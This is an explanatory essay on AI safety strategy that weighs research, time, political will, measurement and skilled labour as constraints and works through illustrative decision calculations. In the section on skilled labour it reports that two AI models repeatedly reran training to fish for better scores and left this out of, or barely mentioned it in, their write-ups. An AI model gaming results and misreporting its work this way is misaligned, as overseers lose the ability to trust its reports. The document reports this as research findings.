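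The advice to ignore hopeless worlds is easy to abuse, because a planner may start ignoring inconvenient ones too. Suppose a safety technique helps only if training methods stay as they are, the leading company adopts it, and rivals are at least a year behind. If each condition has an independent one in three chance, all three hold in one world out of 27. Even if the technique then saved humanity half the time, it would add less than 2 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. A project that added 3 points in every world would be better, though it might never look decisive.

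One response is to plan for something close to the worst case. *AI Neorealism* recommends not relying on how current networks behave, since this might change drastically as models grow. Researchers would instead seek guarantees, such as a very high probability that a system will shut down within a set time. Carlsmith thinks this approach can go too far. People who insist on provable safety may neglect less ambitious methods that work, and people who plan for a world where anyone can turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence may end up supporting a coercive world government. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and dislikes strategies that amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

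One way to settle this is to use his formula. In the made-up example, raising success on very hard problems by ten points adds 3 points overall, and the same gain on moderately hard problems adds 4. The very hard cases therefore deserve nearly as much attention, unless progress on them takes far more resources. It probably does, but planners should argue that openly instead of ignoring the very hard cases.

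### Is knowledge of alignment the main shortage?

*Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go further and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding.

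An older essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, suggested that the ability to align AGI could become the "binding constraint" on deploying it, because society would not allow a company to release a system with, say, a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. If that were right, companies would fund much of the missing research for commercial reasons. So far, companies have kept releasing stronger models without a plan for aligning superintelligence. They can argue that today's models are too weak to be that dangerous.

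Extra safety research could greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also took computing power from capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. This is encouraging for a company reluctant to slow down, but the model assumes that computing power produces safety knowledge. If progress depends on rare ideas, as some critics of Plan A believe, the gains would be smaller.

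*The Problem*, written for MIRI by Bensinger and his co-authors, starts from this lack of knowledge and concludes that governments need to act. This is consistent, because if researchers are decades from a solution and superintelligence is a few years away, adding one more researcher will rarely be enough to solve the problem in time, but a few more decades might be.

### How much does time limit everything else?

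Time looks shorter than it did a year ago. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help.) AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

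Naive extrapolations often fail, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. But AISI warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safety measures. On the invented scale, if the frontier rises by 20 points a year instead of 10 and safety work goes no faster, the frontier passes the safety range in about 17 months instead of five years.

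Time is a strong candidate for the binding constraint because more of it would help with nearly every other need. Nobody can produce time directly, though. A developer with a lead can hold back alone, but otherwise several developers or governments have to hold back together. So for most people who think time is the constraint, the practical task is to make restraint more likely. They also need a plan for using the time, because a pause without safety research mostly postpones the danger.

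### The case for political will

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for working on restraint. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that tries to persuade policymakers, and admits that this may be a conflict of interest. The paper argues that people already know many useful measures and don't apply them. In SaferAI's ratings of AI companies' safety practices, the best score was 35 percent, for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices found among its competitors would score 59 percent, 24 points more than Anthropic, without any new ideas. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly cheap defence against engineered diseases, is still not compulsory in the United States, although the government's AI Action Plan mentions it.

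Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom the essay quotes, once thought fixing misalignment would take a brilliant insight. He now thinks a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become far less hopeful about how many of them AI companies will carry out.

According to CeSIA's head, the main reason for inaction is that few powerful people have had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Politicians have to become aware that experts are worried, then become convinced, then act, and finally be willing to act when it costs them something. Forty members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, about 7 percent of the total, but the essay counts only about three at the last stage. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 contained the word "superintelligence" and one contained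 "takeover". (Searching for exact words misses some concern, and a reader found that about 7 percent raised something like loss of control.)

American AI governance also employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. CeSIA's head would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. The current ratio alone can't show that either mix would be better, because a field may need more researchers than advocates, just as a hospital needs more nurses than fundraisers. The right mix depends on how much the next advocate would achieve compared with the next researcher.

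The evidence on that is mixed. The essay cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The audience is small, so this would take less time than it might seem. If each of the 1,000 most influential policymakers needed ten one-hour conversations (an illustrative figure), the conversations would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Getting the meetings is probably harder. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

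#### Will it rise without help?

The number of members of Congress who discuss these risks has been doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would be discussing them about 15 months after the count stood at 40. Even so, the essay argues against leaving political will to grow on its own and preparing inspection equipment instead. It argues that political will is unlikely to rise fast enough, and that a crisis helps only if people already know what it would mean. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, policymakers asked the essay's author whether the model was just hype.

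Events since July give some support to both sides, though concern has risen much faster than willingness to give anything up. The resignation post by the Anthropic researcher whose fears influenced the Senate talks drew 170 million views, according to Smith. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses as a proposed slowdown. But the Senate talks stalled, and industry insiders told Mills that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026).

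Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic overall. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that political will might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that societies have made efforts on the necessary scale before. If so, preparing for that change could be more useful than trying to bring it about a few weeks sooner.

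#### Will to do what?

More will is useful only if it leads to the right policies. Dean Ball, a critic of early regulation, worries that governments would lock in bad rules. CeSIA's head answers that this danger is small compared with a roughly 50% risk of takeover, but that won't persuade Ball, who thinks the risk is low. Raising the alarm can also backfire if it inspires people to start new AI companies, as it did with OpenAI. The essay replies that advocates now have specific requests to make, such as enforcing the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, though some of these requests may still be wrong. Even a company that copied every good practice in the industry would fall well short of a full score on SaferAI's scale, and nobody knows whether a full score would be enough for superintelligence.

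### Can anyone tell how dangerous a model is?

Much of the disagreement about policy is about the size of the risk, so better measurement might settle more of it than better arguments. Better measurement appeals to sceptics too. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects drastic measures against superintelligence on the grounds that they would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but it recommends that policy make reducing uncertainty a major goal. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, is far more worried. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, and fears that the answers will come too late.

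Measurement is getting harder as it becomes more important, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the abilities that matter most to AI research. Limited access to evidence is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic justified removing most of the key evidence by saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

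Measuring a model's risk and being willing to act on the result are each worth much more when the other is present. Suppose a new model is equally likely to carry a 1 percent or a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and the developer can't tell which. Releasing it carries an average risk of 15.5 percent. A perfect test lowers this to 0.5 percent if the developer always holds back a model that fails. If commercial pressure makes the developer ignore two out of three failures, the risk is still 10.5 percent. Without the test, even a very cautious developer could eliminate the risk only by releasing nothing, which few companies would do for long.

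### Is there enough skilled labour?

All of this work needs people, or AI systems good enough to replace them. If AI could do most safety research, the shortage of experts might disappear within a few years. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test of whether AI can invent a research method. Owen and Bye chose a recent human technique for improving language models after their initial training, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two AI models that had never seen the technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to invent a new method that would beat a strong existing one, and run the experiments themselves.

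Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that gain, but it made training much slower. Compared at similar running times, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their notes indicated that this would inflate the result. Fable wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

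Newer models had probably seen the human technique in training but still failed to match it, so carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them. Models also fell short on other tests of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models in October averaged 65 percent on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

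For now, safety research still needs people with good ideas and the patience to check AI systems' output. But Epoch's test covers only one technique, and newer models may do better on the next one. AI companies also describe a much larger role for their systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of the decisions about its research direction. AI can evidently speed up research a great deal without being able to invent a new method unaided.

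A lack of inventive AI is both good and bad for safety, because the skill that would let AI discover better alignment methods would also let it discover better ways to build superintelligence. A developer could direct its AI towards alignment research, but it would have to choose to do so while its rivals did not, which again requires restraint.

Advocacy may be harder to automate than research. CeSIA's head expects AI to become good at finding ideas and forecasting, but not to speed up the human process of reaching agreement. About 500 people work on AI safety governance, and only about a fifth of them do advocacy. By comparison, more than 3,900 non-governmental organisations have observer status at the UN climate talks. If AI takes over more of the research, trusted people who can talk to governments will become relatively scarcer.

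### A constraint that moves

Evidence from 2026 makes political will a somewhat stronger candidate for the binding constraint than the alternatives, at least for the next year or two. Companies and governments have left cheap measures unused, and more restraint would also provide time. Measurement is a close second, because leaders who are willing to act still need to know when. The case for political will is weaker for anyone who expects alignment to be very hard, since political will can then only provide a delay, and someone still has to use that time to work on alignment. The case also depends heavily on the judgement of professional advocates.

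Removing one constraint exposes another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's view that computing power may limit its research more as other bottlenecks ease. In the slowdown example, agreement is the binding constraint only until its chance passes 50 percent, and then inspection becomes the constraint. If governments could agree within a year but the inspection equipment takes two years to build, engineers have to start building it now, while agreement still looks like the problem.

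## How should strategy change with the model of risk?

Whether political will deserves the most attention depends partly on how hard alignment is, and many other strategic choices also depend on beliefs about the risk. Two people with the same evidence and the same goal can recommend opposite policies because one expects superintelligence in three years and the other in thirty. The five most important beliefs are about how hard alignment is, how much time is left, how fast the last stretch of progress will be, whether rival governments can cooperate, and which catastrophe is most likely.

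### Three strategies on one map

In 2024, Sammy Martin and co-authors compared three broad strategies:

- Cooperative development: governments regulate AI and help trustworthy developers build defensive technology before dangerous AI spreads. No single developer ends up in control.
- Strategic advantage: the United States, perhaps with allies, takes control of the leading AI projects, builds aligned AI first and uses its lead to protect everyone else.
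- Global moratorium: countries jointly halt development above a set level of capability until safety research and institutions catch up.

They rated the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 need techniques that are still experimental, and levels 8 to 10 need a fundamentally new approach, if one exists. They measured the time left until AI could fully replace a remote worker. The table gives the strategy they favour in each case.

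| Alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with much stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

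If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who wins the race, because any winner loses control of what it builds. If alignment is easy but time is short, the greater worry is that many people will get dangerous AI before anyone is prepared, and a single powerful project could respond quickly. If more than 20 years remain, researchers might find a new approach even to a very hard problem, and campaigners who demand a moratorium now could use up their political support too early.

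The map assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts out with no preference among them. Martin and his co-authors think governments are most likely to adopt cooperative development and least likely to adopt a moratorium, which is the strategy best suited to the most dangerous worlds.

They also suggest cooperative development as a default for people who are unsure, because governments can move from it to either of the other two strategies. A race is much harder to leave, since it destroys the trust that a treaty needs. But if Kokotajlo is right that AI will probably automate AI research by the end of 2028, the world is already in the left-hand column of the map, where cooperative development is mostly ruled out.

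### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also described three scenarios that differ in how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods were largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe was plausible, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody could control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and the company's job would be to demonstrate this and warn others.

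Anthropic did not bet on any of the three scenarios. It planned to develop better ways to make AI safe and to tell whether it is safe. Repeated failure to make AI safe would be evidence for the pessimistic scenario, and better ways to tell whether AI is safe would help convince others of it. Anthropic also said it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not.

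Its position in late 2026 is more definite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Hugging Face break-in and faster progress since the summer had convinced him that developers must improve their models more slowly. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, adds that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

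This is roughly the intermediate scenario at a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The complaint has some merit, because the 2023 document put the burden of proof on optimists, and METR has since found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment. A promise to stop is also worth more if the company has written down what evidence would make it stop.

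### A worked decision

Suppose a donor can fund either technical work under a careful leading company or a campaign for a moratorium. These are illustrative chances of survival under each option. The campaign's figures allow for the possibility that it fails.

| Option | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work under a careful leader | 90% | 20% |
| Moratorium campaign | 80% | 50% |

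If p is the chance that alignment is easy, technical work is better when

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p)

which simplifies to 0.1p > 0.3(1 − p), or p > 0.75. Technical work gains 10 points if alignment is easy and loses 30 if it is hard, so "easy" has to be more than three times as likely as "hard".

The threshold is fragile. The next table changes only the campaign's chance of success if alignment is easy.

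| Survival with the campaign if alignment is easy | Technical work is better if the chance of "easy" exceeds |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 85% | 86% |
| 90% | Never better |

Nobody can estimate such a number to within five points. The campaign's figure for hard alignment is just as uncertain. It might fall from 50 to 30 percent if slowing AI also slowed alignment research, as in the case for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. That would lower the threshold from 75 to 50 percent.

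A mistake close to the threshold lowers the chance of survival only slightly. If the chance that alignment is easy is 70 percent, the campaign gives a 71 percent chance of survival and technical work gives 69 percent. The loss is much larger if a donor funds technical work because they are 90 percent sure that alignment is easy, when the evidence supports only 30 percent. That mistake lowers the chance of survival from 59 to 41 percent.

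#### What evidence is worth buying

At the original threshold, both options give a 72.5 percent chance of survival. A perfect test of whether alignment is easy would let the donor choose the right option each time, raising that chance by 7.5 points to 80 percent. If the donor were already 95 percent sure that alignment is easy, the test would add only 1.5 points.

A real test is useful only if its result would probably differ between a world where alignment is easy and one where it is hard. Good behaviour by today's models doesn't meet that standard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but still considers the problem hard. His colleague Jan Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because no model is really superhuman yet. Suppose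 current models would behave well 95 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 90 percent of the time if it is hard. Observing their behaviour then raises the donor's chance of survival by only about 0.4 points.

A test that models would pass 90 percent of the time in an easy world and 30 percent in a hard one would add 4.5 points, more than ten times as much. Researchers might get closer to such a test by planting flaws in strong models and checking whether weaker overseers catch them, then repeating this as the gap between model and overseer grows. The donor should also consider paying to learn more about the other option, the campaign. A trial inspection of a data centre would provide no evidence about alignment, but it could change the estimates for the campaign enough to settle the choice.

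### How much time is left?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends treating the shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal. It advises against waiting for experts to agree, since they may not do so until events settle the matter. It also warns that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time.

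Short timelines favour work that pays off quickly. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that critically dangerous AI arrives. A one-year project has an 80 percent chance of finishing before then, while a five-year project has a 33 percent chance. The longer project has to do about 2.4 times as much good to be equally worthwhile. Training a new generation of researchers may do that much more good, but a slightly better version of something available now would not.

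People can also change how much time is left. Amodei's proposed law would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026) supports this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but estimates, with high uncertainty, that it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which he thinks would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up. He estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, gains two or three days.

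By these estimates, a waiting period of that length would add much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, though he proposes other measures and would let an agency lengthen the wait. Lifland thinks even two years would be far too little. He believes getting the risk very low requires many years, longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. How much time alignment needs is probably their most important disagreement, because a leading country might be able to provide one more year alone, but ten would require an international agreement.

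### How fast will the final advance be?

AI researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff favours cooperative development, because regulators can learn from mistakes and defences have time to spread. A fast takeoff makes a small lead more valuable and leaves less time to consult others, which favours a single project that can decide quickly.

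A fast takeoff is also the best reason for a moratorium, although governments would have more time to negotiate one in a slow takeoff. Martin and his co-authors suggest agreeing on triggers in advance, such as AI that can fully replace human scientists. That would give governments time to negotiate and still let them act quickly once a trigger is met.

The length of a developer's lead determines whether it can pause alone. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a useful pause has to begin before the risk passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect the development that follows, and end before a rival catches up. Suppose safety research halves the risk of resuming every six months, and the risk has to fall to an eighth of its present level. The pause would then have to last 18 months, so a developer with a 12-month lead would need either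 an agreement with its rivals or safety research that halves the risk every four months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests that a slower takeoff would do little to extend a pause. In its model, a leader that pauses alone can hold out for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, whether a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months or 36, though this is close to an assumption because the model fixes how quickly the follower catches up. A planned 36-month agreement between both sides, with matched safety research, remains supportable until about month 26. Doubling the length of both the takeoff and the planned pause extends this only to month 28. If that is roughly right, negotiators shouldn't assume that a slow takeoff would let a treaty last much longer.

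### Will rival governments cooperate?

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, Anthropic also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, since leading developers in several countries would have to agree.

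The chance of agreement does not have to be high for an attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose talks that succeed give an 80 percent chance of survival. Talks that fail give 35 percent, because the country has lost some of its lead, and not trying gives 45. Trying is then better if the talks have more than a 22 percent chance of success. If failure cost only 2 points instead of 10, about 5 percent would be enough. If it cost 20, the talks would need a 36 percent chance. (These figures are illustrative.)

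Diplomats can therefore improve the case for talks by making failure less harmful, even if they can't make success more likely. Martin et al. warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none if it slows only the most careful developers. Governments could reduce that danger by first building the means to monitor all developers, and slowing down substantially only once other governments do too. Lifland would accept more risk. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious.

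### Which catastrophe is most likely?

A strategy can reduce one danger and increase another. The table compares open competition with a single national project that keeps the most dangerous AI to itself. The percentages are invented, and the totals assume that no two catastrophes happen together.

| Danger | Open competition | One national project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 10% |
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | 10% | 2% |
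| War between great powers | 5% | 12% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 5% | 15% |
| Total | 30% | 39% |

Someone who considers only misuse will support the national project, and someone who considers only takeover will be indifferent. Someone who counts all four dangers will find the project worse than competition. But if the risk of misuse were 25 percent under competition and 5 percent under the project, the total risks would be 45 and 42 percent, and the project would be slightly better.

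Good news about alignment should also change these priorities, because it lowers the risk of AI takeover but not the risk of dictatorship. Anthropic anticipated this in 2023, saying that in an optimistic scenario it might turn to helping policymakers with the structural risks of advanced AI.

### Planning without reliable probabilities

All of these calculations need probabilities that nobody can measure. Researchers call a problem deeply uncertain when decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works or which numbers to put into it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) treats climate policy as deeply uncertain, comparing how strategies perform across many models of the economy without assigning each model a probability.

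AI seems to qualify too. Convergence Analysis reports that forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, and that experts' answers change with the wording of the question. In a later tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated for months without coming closer to agreement on the risk from AI.

#### Scenarios

Convergence recommends scenario planning, which means testing a strategy against several plausible futures instead of one forecast. The planner picks a few strategic parameters, lists possible values for each, and combines them into futures. For example, combining Anthropic's three scenarios with three timelines for AGI (about 5 years, about 20 years, or not in the foreseeable future) gives nine futures.

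Considering parameters in combination can reveal things that are missed when they are considered separately. A person might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but prefer the earlier date if alignment is easy, because the benefits would arrive sooner. But the number of combinations grows very quickly. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had 486, and Kilian and colleagues' study of advanced AI, with 14 parameters, had more than 15 million. Kilian and colleagues used expert forecasts to reduce the combinations to four, which made the method depend again on the forecasts it was meant to supplement.

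A planner with only a few scenarios can compare regrets, meaning how much worse each option does than the best option in each scenario. In the donor's decision, technical work reaches its maximum regret of 30 points if alignment is hard, while the campaign's maximum is 10. A donor who wants to minimize the maximum regret would choose the campaign, without having to estimate the chance of either world. The method still relies on the four survival estimates, and it gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one.

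#### Plans made of conditionals

A conditional plan specifies what to do if a given thing happens. Lifland's plan, for example, is to pause and try very hard to negotiate, and to resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, going as slowly as possible without losing to it. In June 2026, Amodei described Anthropic's policy work in a similar way. He said the company had supported transparency laws first so that the evidence they produced could shape stricter rules later, and he now thought it was time for binding regulation.

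Suppose the donor funds technical work and also helps governments prepare to halt AI development if tests go badly. This combination might give an 87 percent chance of survival if alignment is easy and 45 percent if it is hard. A donor who knew whether alignment was easy or hard would do better with one of the original options, but the combination beats both when the probability that alignment is easy is between about 42 and 89 percent.

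That advantage depends on someone noticing the bad result and acting on it while a halt is still possible. If commercial pressure would make everyone ignore the tests, the plan amounts to technical work with a smaller budget.

#### Breadth before depth

Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, objects that most plans follow a single path in which each step relies on the one before. He counts eight conditions in a simplified version of Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he considers the best from a leading company. If each condition had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, there would be a 43 percent chance that all eight were true.

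A breadth-first plan starts with what people would do if each major assumption were false. It includes measures that rely on different conditions, so that one success can be enough. Dickens considers Barnett and Scher's report the broadest plan so far, because it covers how each of four possible futures could end well. The measures could still fail together, and somebody has to work out each path in enough detail to follow it.

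Some measures make sense under nearly every strategy. The 2026 forecasting report lists evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research as investments that are worthwhile across scenarios. Barnett and Scher add better security for models and algorithms, as well as their off switch, which would be useful under Plan A, Plan S or a domestic slowdown.

### When does a portfolio beat a single bet?

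Suppose a funder can split its money between two routes, and success on either would be enough for survival. A route would have a 40 percent chance of success with all the money and normally 30 percent with half, because the best projects get funded first. The table shows how the result of splitting the money depends on the circumstances, again with illustrative numbers.

| Circumstances | Money split | All on one route |
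|---|---|---|
| The routes succeed or fail independently | 51% | 40% |
| The routes succeed or fail together | 30% | 40% |
| Each route halves the other's chance | 28% | 40% |
| Half the money gives a route only a 5% chance | 10% | 40% |

A portfolio is clearly better only in the first row. The last row might describe a treaty campaign that achieves almost nothing until it is large enough to influence several governments at once. A funder should therefore check how its projects interact as well as how good each one looks on its own.

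#### Safety work that speeds up AI

Amadori argues that "all alignment work is capabilities work". His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences between answers. It made models better behaved but also much more useful, and companies went on to use it to build systems that were more capable of harm. He expects the same from interpretability, because engineers can measure gains in capability far more easily than gains in safety.

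Anthropic took the opposite view in 2023, counting this training method as real safety research because later safety techniques built on it. Both views can be right about the past, but strategy depends on whether a technique helps safety more than capability. Amadori's "all" seems too strong, since an audit that shows a model is dangerous, for example, may delay its release. But a company that publishes a new training method should consider what its least careful competitor will do with it.

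#### Races and treaties

A race and a treaty are even harder to combine. A government that prepares to dominate its rivals gives them a reason to doubt its offers of restraint, and perhaps to attack. Keeping a lead as insurance against a failed treaty therefore makes that failure more likely. Some precautions are compatible with both strategies. Protecting models from theft, for example, helps a country keep its lead and helps prevent cheating under a treaty.

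Cappelen and colleagues recommend using accidents to help win a ban. This can similarly conflict with preventing accidents, which oversight requires, but publicising near misses helps both strategies.

### One person, one organisation and the whole field

BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* says a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why?" It adds that a coordinated field does not need everyone to do the same thing. The right amount of variety differs for a person, an organisation and the field.

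One person should usually specialise. Someone who splits their week between interpretability and diplomacy will probably be mediocre at both, and their work is too small a part of the total to need hedging. They should ask where one more person with their skills would add most, which may not be the strategy they consider most promising overall. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* told Anthropic's researchers to continue but thought "the rest of us should go do something else", because current investment seemed to be working. Hubinger agreed that current investment was working for now, but expects the problem to get harder. The commenter's advice may therefore suit a campaigner choosing this year's project better than a student choosing a career.

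An organisation can pursue a few strategies at once if they don't undermine one another. A company that races while it campaigns for a slowdown needs rules for what it will do if the campaign succeeds, or if its own tests go badly. *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a plan of this kind for an imaginary developer called Magma. Magma might automate its own safety research or join a long coordinated pause, and it should revise its plan as it learns more. Such rules are most useful if the company writes them before it knows how much money they will cost.

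The field as a whole should keep several routes open, because its members disagree and some of them must be wrong. Nobody directs the field, but a handful of large funders come closest to planning for it. They can look for neglected routes, pay for evidence that would help everyone choose, and persuade groups not to sabotage each other's work.

One group's judgement is not enough to justify an irreversible step. Suppose ten groups could each start a race to superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that doing so would help. The chance that at least one will start it is then about 65 percent. A group that is almost alone in favouring such a step should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it has made a mistake.
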